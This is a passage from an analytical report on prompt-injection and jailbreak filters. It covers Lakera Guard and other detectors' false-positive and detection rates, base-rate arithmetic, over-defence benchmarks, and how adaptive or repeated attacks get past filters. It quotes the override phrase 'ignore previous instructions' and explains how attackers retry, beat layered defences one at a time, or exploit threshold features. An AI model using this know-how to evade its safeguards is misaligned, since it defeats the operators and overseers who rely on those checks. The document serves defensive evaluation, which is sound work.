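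The timings don't apply exactly to other deployments, because the team called the online services from a single server in the United States and left network delays out of its times for downloaded models. The cost of downloaded models also depends on how many prompts the operator can process at once.

Some systems gave no usable verdict on certain prompts, and the published rates leave those prompts out. The general model gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on a fifth of the content-moderation requests, so its detection rate of 61.9% applies only to the rest. A customer would still have to decide how to handle the requests it didn't judge.

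The conclusion differs from the 2025 one partly because different systems were tested. The earlier comparison didn't include Qwen3Guard and several other strong content-moderation models, and it gave jailbreak detectors a task they weren't designed for. Neither study shows that one type of system is better in general. *BELLS-O* also didn't test long conversations, agents, borderline requests or real customer traffic. The content-moderation test used only 300 benign requests, so even zero false positives is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

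### When a harmless request looks like an attack

Lakera Guard's 81.9% depends on how *BELLS-O* labels prompts. For example, if someone asks for a soup recipe inside a long script that tells the model to ignore its rules, *BELLS-O* labels the prompt benign because the request is harmless, and counts flagging it as a false alarm. A detector that looks for adversarial form would treat the script as an attack, whatever the user asked for.

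The 81.9% is an average over three collections. Lakera Guard flagged 53.6% of the wrapped harmless requests in the team's own collection and about 96% in each of the other two. It flagged about 99% of the harmful requests in those two, so its decisions there depended almost entirely on the wrapper. In the team's own collection, it sometimes distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, flagging 92% of the harmful and 8% of the harmless requests for one lightly altered type of prompt.

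One of the two collections is weak evidence on false positives because all 836 of its benign prompts are versions of the same sentence. They show how Lakera Guard responds to hundreds of wrappers around that sentence, but very little about how it responds to different harmless requests.

Labelling by harm makes the most sense for a public chatbot whose operator mainly wants to prevent dangerous answers. People use role play and fiction for innocent reasons, and a request for a soup recipe is harmless however it is worded. A filter that flags nearly every wrapper doesn't help the operator identify which users wanted something dangerous. GPT-5.2 made this distinction much better, though it was slower and cost more.

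Labelling prompts as attacks by their form, even when the request is harmless, makes the most sense when the model can act on a company's data. An ordinary customer has little reason to paste in a script for disabling a model's rules. Someone who uses one to ask for a soup recipe may be testing the script before using it for a harmful request. The usual definition of prompt injection also doesn't require harm.

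Lakera's own material supports parts of both positions. In a worked example in *prompt injection attacks*, Lakera says its filter detects both the attempt to override instructions, which is a matter of form, and the sensitive subject of the request. But it also says the filter detects "malicious intent", which a request for soup would normally lack.

Changing the sensitivity might not be enough for a customer who prefers to label prompts by harm. Lakera explains that the setting controls how confident a detector must be, not how severe the threat must be. A more lenient setting would flag fewer prompts overall, but the detector may well be most confident about the prompts with the most elaborate wrappers, including those around harmless requests.

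The scores depend on how the prompts are labeled. If every wrapped prompt in the team's own collection counted as an attack, Lakera Guard's detection rate there would be about 81% and GPT-5.2's about 74%. The collection would then contain no benign prompts, so it would give no false-positive rate for either system. That rate is the most damaging number in Lakera Guard's current results.

The labels may also explain why the general models did best on jailbreaks and the dedicated detectors did best on injections. The team asked the general models about harm, which is the basis of the jailbreak labels, while the dedicated detectors check for attempts to redirect the model, as the injection labels do.

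In the 2025 test, Mariaccia and colleagues considered wrapped harmless requests ambiguous, so they left them out of the score and measured reactions to them separately. This was a better way to handle the disagreement, because readers can apply either scoring rule if they see separate flag rates for plain harmless, wrapped harmless and harmful requests.

### Lakera Guard from one test to the next

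The labelling dispute doesn't explain all of Lakera Guard's false positives. For the content-moderation test, the team chose 300 everyday requests that were clearly benign and had no wrapper, and the product flagged about 61 of them. The table lists Check Point's claim for the product and the independent test results.

| Source and date | Test data | Label rule | Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
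|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point's claim, Sept 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Above 98% | Below 0.5% |
| Palit and Woods, tools gathered in 2024 | 500 prompts, alone | Malicious intent | Not stated | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| Palit and Woods, tools gathered in 2024 | Same prompts with system prompt | Malicious intent | Not stated | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Palit and Woods, tools gathered in 2024 | deepset collection | Collection's own labels | Not stated | 70.7% | 0.7% |
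| Mariaccia and colleagues, early 2025 | Jailbreaks and plain benign requests | Harm, with wrapped harmless requests left out | Not stated | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| *BELLS-O*, 2026 | Plain requests | Harm | Default policy | 89.6% | 20.3% |
| *BELLS-O*, 2026 | Jailbreaks | Harm, with wrapped harmless requests counted as benign | Default policy | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| *BELLS-O*, 2026 | deepset collection | Collection's own labels | Default policy | 91.6% | 16.0% |
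| *BELLS-O*, 2026 | Second injection collection | Collection's own labels | Default policy | 99.5% | 12.8% |

Only the two deepset rows can be compared closely, because both teams used the same 263 attacks and 399 benign prompts. Between the tests, attacks caught rose from about 186 to 241, and false alarms rose from about 3 to 64. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

The same detector might have produced both results at different thresholds, so we can't conclude from them that Lakera Guard got better or worse. Lakera may also have changed the detector, or trained it on this public collection, in the meantime. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to run both versions at the same false-positive rate.

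The change would barely have shown in the accuracy figure, which was 87.9% in the first test and about 87.0% in the second, but a customer would have noticed the increase from 3 false alarms to 64.

The sensitivity setting probably caused many of the false positives in the 2026 test. The team used Lakera's default policy without stating its sensitivity level, but the default is normally L4, which Lakera calls "Paranoid". Lakera's own sample policies are more lenient. The one in *toxic content generation* sets the attack detector to L2, and the one in the worked example on injections sets it to L1.

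Lakera could fairly object that the team tested the default setting, which it advises customers not to use for evaluations. But the default is what customers get if they change nothing, and Lakera promotes its ready-made policies as a way to get started in five minutes, with "few false positives". The 2026 results are good evidence of how the product performs as supplied, but weak evidence of how it performs after a customer has adjusted it.

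The product can also change while a customer's settings stay the same. The *BELLS-O* team had run an earlier version of its content-moderation test about six months before. Between the two tests, Lakera Guard's false-positive rate on plain requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, and its detection rate on answers rose by 7.8 percentage points. The team had also changed some of its own procedures, but it considers a vendor update the most likely cause.

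None of the independent results in the table matches both the detection rate and the false-positive rate that Check Point claims. The 99.5% detection rate on the second injection collection exceeds the advertised rate, but the false-positive rate there is at least 25 times the advertised maximum. The 0.7% false-positive rate on the deepset collection comes close to the advertised rate, but the product detected only 70.7% of attacks. These results therefore give a buyer who keeps the default policy no independent support for expecting both rates at once. They don't prove the claim false, because Check Point hasn't said what data or setting it used, and a customer's ordinary traffic may be much easier to classify than these tests.

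### Which vendors testers can reach

Lakera Guard appears in all three tests partly because Lakera lets people try it. Palit and Woods found that only four of the nine proprietary sellers offered free trials, and others did not respond when they asked for access. They single out Lakera for giving them free access, which they see as a sign that the company is open to outside scrutiny.

The *BELLS-O* team couldn't get access to two commercial guardrails, and some free trials didn't allow enough requests for one complete run. The team ran Azure's text filter on requests only once, instead of five times, and therefore treats the result as indicative.

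None of the three studies has results for the guardrails sold by Amazon, Google Cloud or CrowdStrike. Only the Edinburgh study covers Azure's Prompt Shields, since the Azure filter in the 2026 test is a different product. Mariaccia and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test the filters that large AI companies use with their own models.

Vendors that allow testing risk bad publicity that others avoid. Independent testing found an 81.9% false-positive rate for Lakera, while a company that refused access has no independent results. A buyer who treats the absence of bad results as a good sign would favor the company that refused.

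Palit and Woods suggest that testing the whole market would require either a larger research budget or a partner with enough influence to persuade vendors to participate. They cite MITRE as an example, a US non-profit that already evaluates other security products.

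## What false positives cost the deployer

Even a false-positive rate below 1%, like Lakera Guard's best result in independent tests, can cause serious problems for a deployer, because nearly all the traffic in most applications is benign. The severity depends on how rare attacks are, how many checks each task goes through, and how closely customers' harmless text resembles an attack.

### From error rates to alarms

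A filter's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, follows from three numbers: the base rate *b* (the share of traffic that is an attack), the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*. Out of *N* inputs, *bN* are attacks, and the filter flags *dbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* inputs are benign, and the filter flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels *N*:

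precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Suppose an application receives one million requests a day, 100 of them attacks. Its filter has a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the limits that Check Point advertised for Lakera. The filter catches 98 attacks but also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 benign requests. Only 98 of the roughly 5,100 daily alarms are real, a precision of 1.9%.

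A flag is still useful, because the filter is 196 times as likely to flag an attack as a benign request. It raises the chance that a request is an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 52, which may justify a closer look but hardly justifies treating the sender as an attacker.

If the false-positive rate falls to 0.05%, the filter raises about 500 false alarms instead of 5,000, and precision rises to 16%. Perfect detection at the original false-positive rate would add only two true alarms and leave precision at 2%. When attacks are rare, precision therefore depends mostly on the false-positive rate, which CrowdStrike left out of its 99% claim.

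The table shows the precision of a filter with 98% detection.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | 1% false positives | 0.5% false positives | 0.05% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 66% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 16% | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 2% | 16% |
| 8 in a million | 0.08% | 0.16% | 1.5% |

Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their strongest in-house detector, which had an F1 of 0.988 on a test set where about half the inputs were attacks. Its precision would be 89% if one input in ten were an attack, 43% at one in 100 and 7% at one in 1,000.

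### How rare attacks are

The rate of 100 attacks in a million requests is an assumption. The best measurement of a real base rate is for web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in a million.

This figure is a lower bound, because a phrase search misses injections with unfamiliar wording. It is also an average, and the confirmed pages came from only 285 hosts. An agent that uses one of those sites could encounter injections often, but most agents would rarely encounter any.

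The search phrases appeared on 20,350 pages, and Khodayari and colleagues found no injection on more than half of them, even though the search wrongly matched only about 9 pages in a million. That rate is far below any false-positive rate that Lakera advertises. Many of the false matches came from tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection.

Attacks may be more common among typed prompts. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of longer malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of the prompts it observed. That is 100 times the assumed base rate, but it counts detections, which can include false alarms. If a filter flags a share *s* of its traffic, the true base rate is (*s* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), where *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate. With 98% detection, a flagged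 share of 1% would mean that about 0.5% of prompts were attacks if the false positive rate were 0.5%, and would be consistent with no attacks if it were 1%.

The closest thing to a deployer's own record comes from a deployed browser agent. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, collected pages the agent had read over about a year. The agent's classifier had flagged roughly 603,000 of them, and the researchers added a daily sample of pages that matched keyword patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three language models judge each page twice, and kept a page if at least four of the six votes called it an injection. Only 58,036 of 1.09 million pages (5.3%) passed.

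Almost half of the pages came from the keyword sample, so that 5.3% isn't the classifier's precision. But in this deployment, the vote confirmed at most 11% of the pages the classifier flagged, even assuming that the classifier flagged every confirmed page and that every duplicate was one of its flags. The vote may have rejected some real attacks, and the agent's operator may have set the classifier to flag generously.

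### How checks add up in an agent

A chatbot filter may check each request once, but an agent's filter may check the result of every tool call. If the false-positive rate is 1% per check and the errors are independent, a harmless task with 20 checks has an 81.8% chance (0.99^20) of passing them all, so the filter stops 18.2% of such tasks.

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.5% per check would stop 9.5% of harmless tasks over 20 checks. To keep that share to 1% or less, the deployer needs a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per check, a twentieth of the 1% rate at which testers commonly compare detectors.

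Long texts make this worse if the detector reads them in segments. If each of the 20 tool results fills ten segments, the detector runs 200 checks per task, and a 1% false-positive rate per segment would stop 87% of harmless tasks. Long texts can also be harder to classify. *PIShield* (2025), which promotes a competing detector, reports extremely high false-positive rates for three research detectors on two collections of long benign texts.

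In practice, one false alarm in a task makes another more likely, because the same detector reads results from the same tools, in the same format and often about the same subject. Twenty checks, each with a 1% false positive rate, would stop 1% of tasks if all the errors fell in the same tasks and 20% if no two did, so the 18% for independent errors is close to the worst case. In Liu's replay of AgentDojo tasks, PIGuard blocked 60% of tasks, whereas independent errors would have blocked about 70% of tasks of average length.

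Clustered false positives stop fewer tasks in total than random ones, but they repeatedly affect the same users. A user could retry after a random error, but a detector normally gives the same text the same score each time, so a harmless calendar entry that stops a task today will stop it again tomorrow. A 1% false-positive rate could therefore mean a minor nuisance for every customer or a useless product for one customer in 100.

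### Harmless words that look like attacks

Over-defence, which means flagging benign text because it resembles an attack, is one cause of such repeated errors. A detector trained on many attacks that begin "ignore previous instructions" may learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack, and then flag a programmer's question about whether it is safe to ignore a warning.

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure this. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign texts, and picked those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed words that had little to do with injections. The language model generated 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of the remaining trigger words, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

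The table shows how often each detector wrongly flagged these sentences, along with its detection rate on attacks from two other benchmarks.

| Detector | NotInject sentences flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard (later PIGuard) | 12.7% | 77.4% |
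| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

Meta's first Prompt Guard let through only three of the 339 benign sentences in NotInject. Llama Guard 3 did best on NotInject, but it also missed most of the attacks it was tested on. Because NotInject contains only benign text, a filter that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

Li and Liu also proposed a remedy. They ran their detector on each entry in its vocabulary separately. A single word can't be an attack, so any word that the detector flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 benign sentences containing such words, added them to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences that it flagged fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, and its detection rate rose slightly. When they instead continued training the existing detector on the new sentences, the share fell only to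 31.9%.

The remedy worked on sentences built around trigger words, but PIGuard still flagged 29.5% of the benign tool outputs in Liu's AgentDojo test. Many of those outputs contained no instruction-like words, so the remedy evidently doesn't correct a bias towards flagging unfamiliar formats.

### PIDS-Bench and the limits of tuning

PIDS-Bench covers more sources of error than NotInject. Shire and Kim trained three detectors for it, one based on word statistics and two on the small language models DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They also tested four released detectors. The benchmark has an ordinary test set and five "stress sets". The table gives the results of the DeBERTa detector, the strongest of the three they trained on the ordinary test set.

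| Stress set | Contents | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-benign | Harmless prompts about security, instructions or model behaviour | 1,472 | Flagged 38% |
| Obfuscated attacks | Attacks with disguised characters | 405 | Caught 98.7% |
| Domain shift | Medical, legal, financial and programming texts, half of them attacks | 2,000 | F1 of 0.960 |
| Structural shift | Prompts in altered formats, half of them attacks | 1,998 | Flagged 81% of benign texts |
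| Balanced subtypes | Six kinds of attack, plus benign prompts | 2,297 | F1 of 0.988 |

The detector did well on disguised attacks and new subjects, and failed mainly on benign text. It was trained on the same disguises, so its 98.7% score doesn't show how well it would handle new ones. The benign texts in the structural-shift test are prompts from the hard-benign set in a new format, so that result reflects both the hard prompts and the format change. An opening that resembled an application's own instructions had the largest effect, and the detector flagged 92% of the benign texts that had one.

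The DistilBERT detector also failed in opposite ways on programming and legal texts, which the averages don't show. On programming texts, it caught only 43.5% of attacks but raised few false alarms. On legal texts, it caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about a quarter of the benign texts, although the false alarm rate varied widely between training runs.

Shire and Kim wrote 600 of the prompts in the hard-benign set and took the other 872 from public collections, choosing those by topic without regard to any detector's verdict. The DeBERTa detector flagged 48% of the prompts they wrote and 31% of the public ones. Wrong labels don't explain these rates. A second annotator, who saw neither the original labels nor the detectors' verdicts, agreed with the original label on 199 of 200 sampled prompts.

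How often the detector flagged public prompts depended heavily on their source and style. It flagged 37% of prompts from LMSYS, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. It also flagged 59% of prompts with an explicit instruction structure, such as a request to act as a certain character, and 25% of the rest. Two companies could therefore buy the same filter and see very different flag rates because their customers write differently.

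Raising the threshold, a deployer's natural response, did not reduce false positives enough in Shire and Kim's tests. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in small steps, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the ordinary test set while flagging no more than 10% of the public hard-benign prompts. This was true for all three detectors in all five training runs. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest average false-positive rates were 22.6% for DeBERTa, 24.1% for the word-statistics detector and 27.7% for DistilBERT.

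Raising the threshold doesn't help because the detectors give high scores to benign prompts. In one run, the DeBERTa detector gave 32% of the hard-benign prompts a score of 0.9 or more, as high as it gave many attacks. A threshold high enough to let those prompts through would let those attacks through too. Rescaling the scores doesn't help either, because it leaves their order unchanged.

This result applies to the three detectors trained for the study. ProtectAI's released detector flagged only 8.3% of the public prompts at its default threshold, but its F1 of 0.904 on the ordinary test set was too low, so it also failed the combined requirement. The 10% limit was generous, since few businesses would accept blocking a tenth of their customers' questions about security.

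Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts with security-related wording to the training data. The DeBERTa detector's false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public prompts. DistilBERT's rate on the public prompts fell from 46.1% to 39.0%, which could be chance with only five runs. Training with 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts gave similar results.

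The extra prompts resembled the ones Shire and Kim had written for the test, so the detectors probably learned that style rather than the general difference between discussing an attack and attempting one. A vendor that writes both the extra training prompts and the over-defence test could make the same mistake and report almost no false positives even if its customers see many. Extra prompts drawn from public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not test that.

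NotInject and the hard-benign set were built to provoke errors, so neither estimates the false-positive rate in ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim warn against reading their figures that way. A deployer can roughly estimate its own rate by weighting the rates on each test set by its mix of messages. If 1% of benign messages resembled the public hard-benign prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test set, the DeBERTa detector would flag about 1.5% of all benign messages. If 20% did, as might happen at a help desk for programmers, it would flag about 7.3%.

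### The case for very low false-positive rates

*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that because attacks are so rare, testers should compare detectors at false-positive rates of 1% and well below. The argument is strongest for a company that provides a language model and scans everything its users send. Much of that traffic is ordinary chat, in which people have no reason to plant an injection against themselves, so almost any flag on it is a false alarm.

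In the first test, on about 24,000 texts, Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of injections and flagged 2.9% of benign texts at its default threshold of 0.5. Reducing false positives to 1% required raising the threshold to 0.99988, which lowered detection to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% detection at 1% false positives on its own test data.

The PromptShield paper also presents a new detector of the same name and compares it with earlier ones at four false-positive rates. The table shows some of the detection rates.

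| Detector | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield (8 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (184 million parameters) | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The large PromptShield model has a detection rate of 94.8% at a 1% false positive rate. For a customer who could tolerate only one false alarm in 2,000 benign inputs (0.05%), the detection rate drops to 47.5%. The smaller model's detection rate falls to zero at that level because no usable threshold achieves it.

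PromptShield's lead over its rivals is probably overstated. Jacob and colleagues trained it on attacks built with the same methods as most of the test attacks, though with different wording and source texts. They had checked that several rivals had not trained on the test data. They also set every detector's threshold on the test data and acknowledge that they should have used separate validation data. The results at a 0.05% false positive rate are the least certain, since that rate means at most 12 false alarms in a test of this size.

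Testing at low false-positive rates still makes sense despite these problems, but a very low rate isn't always the best choice. In the example with one million requests and 100 attacks, the large model would catch about 95 attacks a day at a 1% false-positive rate, with 10,000 false alarms. At 0.05%, it would catch about 48, with 500 false alarms. The stricter threshold therefore misses about one more attack for every 200 false alarms it avoids.

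The stricter setting is therefore worthwhile only if the average missed attack costs the deployer less than about 200 false alarms do. That is plausible for a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, but much less so for an agent that can transfer money, where one successful attack could cost more than thousands of interrupted tasks.

### Costs and ways to reduce them

Shire and Kim, Li and Liu, and Jacob and colleagues all argue that false alarms are expensive, but none measured the cost in a working business. A deployer has to estimate that cost from the number of alarms and what happens after each one.

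A false positive most directly harms the deployer by stopping a legitimate task. Shire and Kim point out that a user can sometimes get past a model's mistaken refusal by rephrasing the request, whereas a blocked input never reaches the model. Some blocked users will contact customer support. If one in 20 did, the 5,000 daily false alarms in the earlier example would produce 250 support requests a day.

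Human review avoids some lost tasks but is slow and labour-intensive. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each alarm, 5,100 alarms a day would take 170 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers would see about 51 false alarms for every real attack and might start approving everything out of habit. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the 600 daily alarms would take 20 hours.

A second automatic check on flagged items is much cheaper. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% of injections in web pages and flagged 4% of benign pages. If it rechecked the 5,100 alarms with the same accuracy, about 78 real attacks and 200 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 2% to 28%, but 20 attacks that the first filter had caught would get through.

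This estimate is optimistic because it treats the two checks as independent. The benign items that reach the second check are those that most resembled attacks in the first, so the second will probably flag more than 4% of them. A language model may also refuse to judge an item. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge 25% to 30% of the pages in the same tests. Counting those refusals as flags raised its false-positive rate on HTML pages from 6.5% to 23.6%.

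Rechecking only the flagged items saves a lot of money. Chen and colleagues put the cost of the leading general models at $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000 pages, compared with about $0.18 for their own small detector. At those prices, a general model would cost at least $18,950 a day to check a million pages, and about $97 to $920 a day to check only 5,100. Shorter inputs, such as chat messages, should cost less.

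Li and Liu measured 15 milliseconds per text for their detector and 7.9 seconds for GPT-4o. Sending only flagged texts to GPT-4o would therefore also save time. The average delay would be about 56 milliseconds, though the few users with flagged requests would wait about eight seconds.

Log-only mode, like Google Cloud's "inspect only" setting, prevents lost tasks but provides no protection. It is most useful before launch. When attacks are very rare, almost every alarm is false, so the share of traffic flagged is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. In the running example, the filter would flag 0.51% of requests, close to its true false-positive rate of 0.5%. The log can't be used to measure how many attacks the filter missed.

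Deployers can also set a different threshold for each application. *PIGuard onnx*, the Hugging Face page for a repackaged version of PIGuard, recommends blocking only at scores of 0.9 or more because the default of 0.5 blocks too much benign text. A higher threshold helps with borderline cases, but not with harmless text that the detector scores near 1.

A detector built for one application can do better than a general one. When Jacob and colleagues left ordinary chat out of PromptShield's training data, its detection rate on application data at 0.05% false positives rose from 53.7% to 70.9%. At the same threshold, its false-positive rate on ordinary chat rose from 0.06% to 0.32%. A company that screens only documents for a summarising tool could accept more false positives on chat in return for better detection, but the provider of a public chatbot probably could not.

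An agent's operator can also reduce the number of checks. A fixed confirmation from the company's own software, such as a message that a password has changed, contains no outside text, so scanning it adds false alarms without adding protection. If only five of an agent's 20 tool results could contain outside text, scanning just those five would stop 4.9% of harmless tasks at a 1% false-positive rate, instead of 18.2%. The operator has to choose which results to scan based on where the text comes from, not its format. Shire and Kim caution that if thresholds depend on a feature attackers can control, such as a JSON wrapper, attackers may use it to evade the filter.

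## From a detector's score to the protection of a live system

Most of the tests behind published detection rates are static, meaning that a tester runs a fixed list of attacks through the detector and counts how many it flags. Static tests leave out attackers who tailor their input to get past the filter. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the detector's responses and adjusts. An attacker's chance of getting through a live system also depends on how many tries the system allows and on what the language model does with an attack that the filter misses.

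### Why a static score is an upper bound

Schulhoff points out in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that the usual test prompts were written to attack other models, not the guardrail under test, so the guardrail looks better than it is. Schulhoff runs a company that sells attack testing and benefits from this argument, but researchers at Lakera, a guardrail vendor, agree. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) write that model providers easily block many of the attacks in public benchmarks, which makes the results too optimistic. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that a successful injection takes repeated refinement based on the system's responses, and that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

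An adaptive attacker can start with the static list and then try other attacks, so they will do at least as well as the list did. The static detection rate is therefore the most a customer should expect against such an attacker. A filter may catch a larger share of live attacks than it did in a hard test if most attackers paste in old prompts from the internet. A test can also understate a filter's detection rate if it includes texts the filter was never meant to flag, as BIPIA did for several detectors.

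In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) evaded six detection systems, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Meta's Prompt Guard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke through 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found attack success rates near zero. These results come from skilled researchers attacking particular versions, so they don't measure how often real attackers succeed.

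### Fifty tries against a 98% filter

Suppose a filter has a 98% chance of catching each attack and the tries are independent. An attacker who tries 50 times then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of getting at least one attack through. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the chance that one try succeeds and *K* is the number of tries.

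| Detection rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 98% | 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

An attacker needs about 35 tries for an even chance of getting past the 98% filter and about 69 for the 99% filter. Neither number is much of an obstacle to someone who can automate the attempts.

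The model may still refuse an attack that passes the filter. If it refused half of the attacks that reached it, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries against a filter that blocks 98% of attacks would fall from 64% to 39%.

Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not fit adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. Real tries are rarely independent. Fifty copies of one prompt normally get the same score, so they count as a single try, with a 2% chance of passing. Variations on one idea fall between identical copies and independent tries. If one attacker in ten has an approach that the filter catches 80% of the time, and the filter always catches the other nine attackers, its average detection rate is still 98%, but after 50 tries each, only about 10% of the attackers will have got through.

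That example assumes attackers never change their approach. An attacker who learns from each refusal may find a weakness, and the chance of passing then rises with every try, so the 64% can be too low. It can also be too high if the tries are correlated.

A single-attempt success rate can't simply be extrapolated with the formula, as February 2026 measurements on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 show. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight attempts and almost 100% well before 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed all 200 times. These figures describe a model and its maker's safeguards, not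 a commercial filter.

VentureBeat reports that, for the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic published both the share of browser attacks that succeeded and the share of test environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded. Check Point, CrowdStrike and AWS accompany the claims discussed earlier with no figure for repeated attempts.

Even when a filter always gives the same verdict on a prompt, the model behind it usually chooses its words partly at random. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one answer per request, their evaluators counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, their stricter evaluator judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. A simple keyword check counted at least one success for every request, though some of those answers were incoherent or off topic. An attack that passes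 the filter but fails on the model may therefore succeed when the same prompt is sent again.

### What account bans change

Banning accounts limits how many tries an attacker gets. If the operator closes an account after three flags, an attacker facing the 98% filter has about a 6% chance of getting something past it before losing the account. To get back to a 64% chance, the attacker would need 17 accounts. The ban therefore provides more protection if opening an account requires a company registration and a credit check than if it takes a minute and an email address.

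Pfister and colleagues tested a similar rule on data from Lakera's Gandalf game, in which players try to extract a password. They took the attacks that had got past all of their individual defences and simulated ending a player's session after three flags. With the combined defence, the rule would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had already triggered three flags.

The rule also locks out legitimate users. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, someone who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have an 88% chance of being flagged at least three times if the errors were independent. An operator would therefore have to count flags within a session or a short period.

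Bans do little against indirect injection, because someone who plants text on a web page has no account to lose. They also don't stop attackers from sharing what works. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models an attacker's chance of success as a function of time spent, with and without safeguards. Its simulation includes a date on which someone releases a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request. After that date, all simulated attackers progress as fast as they would without safeguards.

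### Whether a filter can be a security boundary

Vendors and model developers often concede that filters miss attacks. Microsoft (2025) describes Prompt Shields as a probabilistic classifier and says it designs its own systems to prevent damage when an injection gets through. Google DeepMind (2025) says no model is completely immune and that its goal is to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". They argue that filters are useful because they can be combined with other defences, can be updated quickly, and make attacks harder and more expensive.

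There is good evidence that combining defences helps. Pfister and colleagues ran the last prompt of each Gandalf session through three defences, and all three blocked the same prompt only 14.5% of the time, so each caught attacks that another missed. In the level that combined the defences, 2.9% to 6.4% of players still extracted the password, depending on the version of the game. All these players had already beaten each defence separately.

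Layering detectors helps less if attackers can learn to beat one layer at a time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares independent attempts with those of an attacker who, having broken a defence once, can always break it again. If three independent layers each miss 2% of attacks, an attacker who learns nothing needs 125,000 tries on average to pass all three at once, while one who solves the layers in turn needs about 150.

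Static tests also leave out the defender's ability to adapt. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025), a Cisco paper, describes a system for deploying new detection rules without interrupting customers' work. Lakera claims that its filter learns from more than 100,000 new adversarial samples a day. A fix prompted by an attack on one customer could protect all the others. But the vendor has to find the attack first, and the filter doesn't raise an alarm for attacks it misses.

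There is little evidence on whether the extra effort of bypassing guardrails deters attackers. Schulhoff says guardrails didn't discourage participants in live attack contests, even when getting through took longer. But contestants have come to break the system, whereas a criminal might move on to an easier target. Neither the vendors nor Schulhoff reports how many real attackers give up.

Critics object to relying on a probability at all. Simon Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", writes that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that no product can fully remove the risk, because language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data. David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection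 and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, David C suggests, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

A security boundary in this sense holds regardless of what text the model receives. If an email assistant can draft messages but only the user can send them, an injection that passes every filter still can't make the assistant send one. If the assistant can send messages itself, a filter only makes an unwanted message less likely. Microsoft draws the same distinction and says only deterministic defences provide firm guarantees.

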